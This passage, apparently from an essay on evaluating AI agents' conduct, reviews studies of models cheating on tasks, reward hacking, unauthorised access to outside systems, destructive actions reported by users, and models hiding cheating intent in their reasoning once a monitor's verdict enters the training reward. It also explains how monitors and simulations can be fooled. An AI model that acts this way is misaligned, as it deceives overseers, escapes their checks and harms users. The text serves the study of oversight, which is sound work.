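Another hopeful argument is that small and large misconduct go together. Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA's article cites an Anthropic study from August 2026 that supports this view, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. If that holds generally, a low cheating rate on ordinary tasks is reassuring. But the study started from models that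 had learned to cheat, so it doesn't show that a model which hasn't learned to cheat is safe.

The effects of training may also spread further than those of context. In Vaid's study, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had shown them no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The tendency mostly did not carry over to the fresh agent because the model itself had not changed. Training does change the model, so a habit learned there can appear in every conversation.

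Tests of conduct are good evidence of how a model will behave in everyday work that resembles the tests. A company choosing an agent to write software has good reason to prefer one that cheats in 1% of varied scenarios to one that cheats in 60%. Tests are weaker evidence of how a model would behave if it could escape human control, because testers can only simulate that situation, and a model that wanted to escape would have strong reason to behave well whenever it suspected a simulation.

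### Replays and records

Replays with changed details are the best available way to find out why a model acted as it did, because they start from a real event and can distinguish a mistaken belief about the target from indifference to harm. But they test only the explanations that researchers think of, and the model must treat the replay as real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it too often suspected a simulation. They also put their corrections in the model's summary of its work, whereas an operator would more often put such limits in the instructions, where a model might follow them better.

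Records of what models did when nobody was testing their character are less open to this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for incidents like four already known, in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the set that contained the fourth incident, which shows that the findings depend heavily on which transcripts are searched.

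Those transcripts came from tests and training runs, among other sources, so they aren't a sample of everyday use. A model acting as reviewer can also miss misconduct if the written reasoning makes it sound legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues report that this is why one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents.

Users' complaints are evidence of how AI agents behave in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. About 17% involved destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, and the language model that sorted the reports rated 3.4% of them severe. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many runs passed without incident, so the reports can't establish how often agents misbehave. Testers can use them to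 choose which kinds of misconduct to include in the next set of scenarios. The reports will contain few cases of a model facing a tempting opportunity to misbehave, because such opportunities are rare in everyday use.

### Inside access and internal workings

Outside assessors with access to a company's records and staff can answer some questions that conduct leaves open. UK AISI's researchers could read Mythos 5's full reasoning but knew too little about its training to say whether the newer models had better values or were better at spotting tests. Someone who could see what Anthropic had changed in training, and talk to the staff who changed it, would be better able to tell. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide-ranging access to transcripts for an investigation of the four earlier incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with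 it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. An assessor on such terms depends on the company's cooperation and the records it has kept, and still has to infer values from evidence even if those records are complete.

The most direct evidence would come from the model's internal workings, as it would for Alice at the poker table. Vaid made a small attempt with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose internal activity anyone can examine, by training a probe (a simple detector) to recognise the activity that occurs when the model reads that cheating is permitted. On a scale where 0 is the level for working alone and 1 is the level after explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored .49 (confidence interval .36 to .61), and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored .35 (.22 to .47). This fits the idea that the agents took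 acceptance as permission, but the intervals overlap, and the model is far smaller than the ones companies now deploy. The probe also shows only that the activity resembles what occurs after permission, not whether it caused the cheating.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read, and most of what UK AISI learned about motives came from it. However, the reasoning can omit what led to an act, and training can make it more misleading. Vaid describes an experiment in which a monitor caught cheating by reading models' reasoning. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models under strong pressure to score well kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. A developer who punishes bad motives in a model's reasoning may therefore make its motives impossible to read there.
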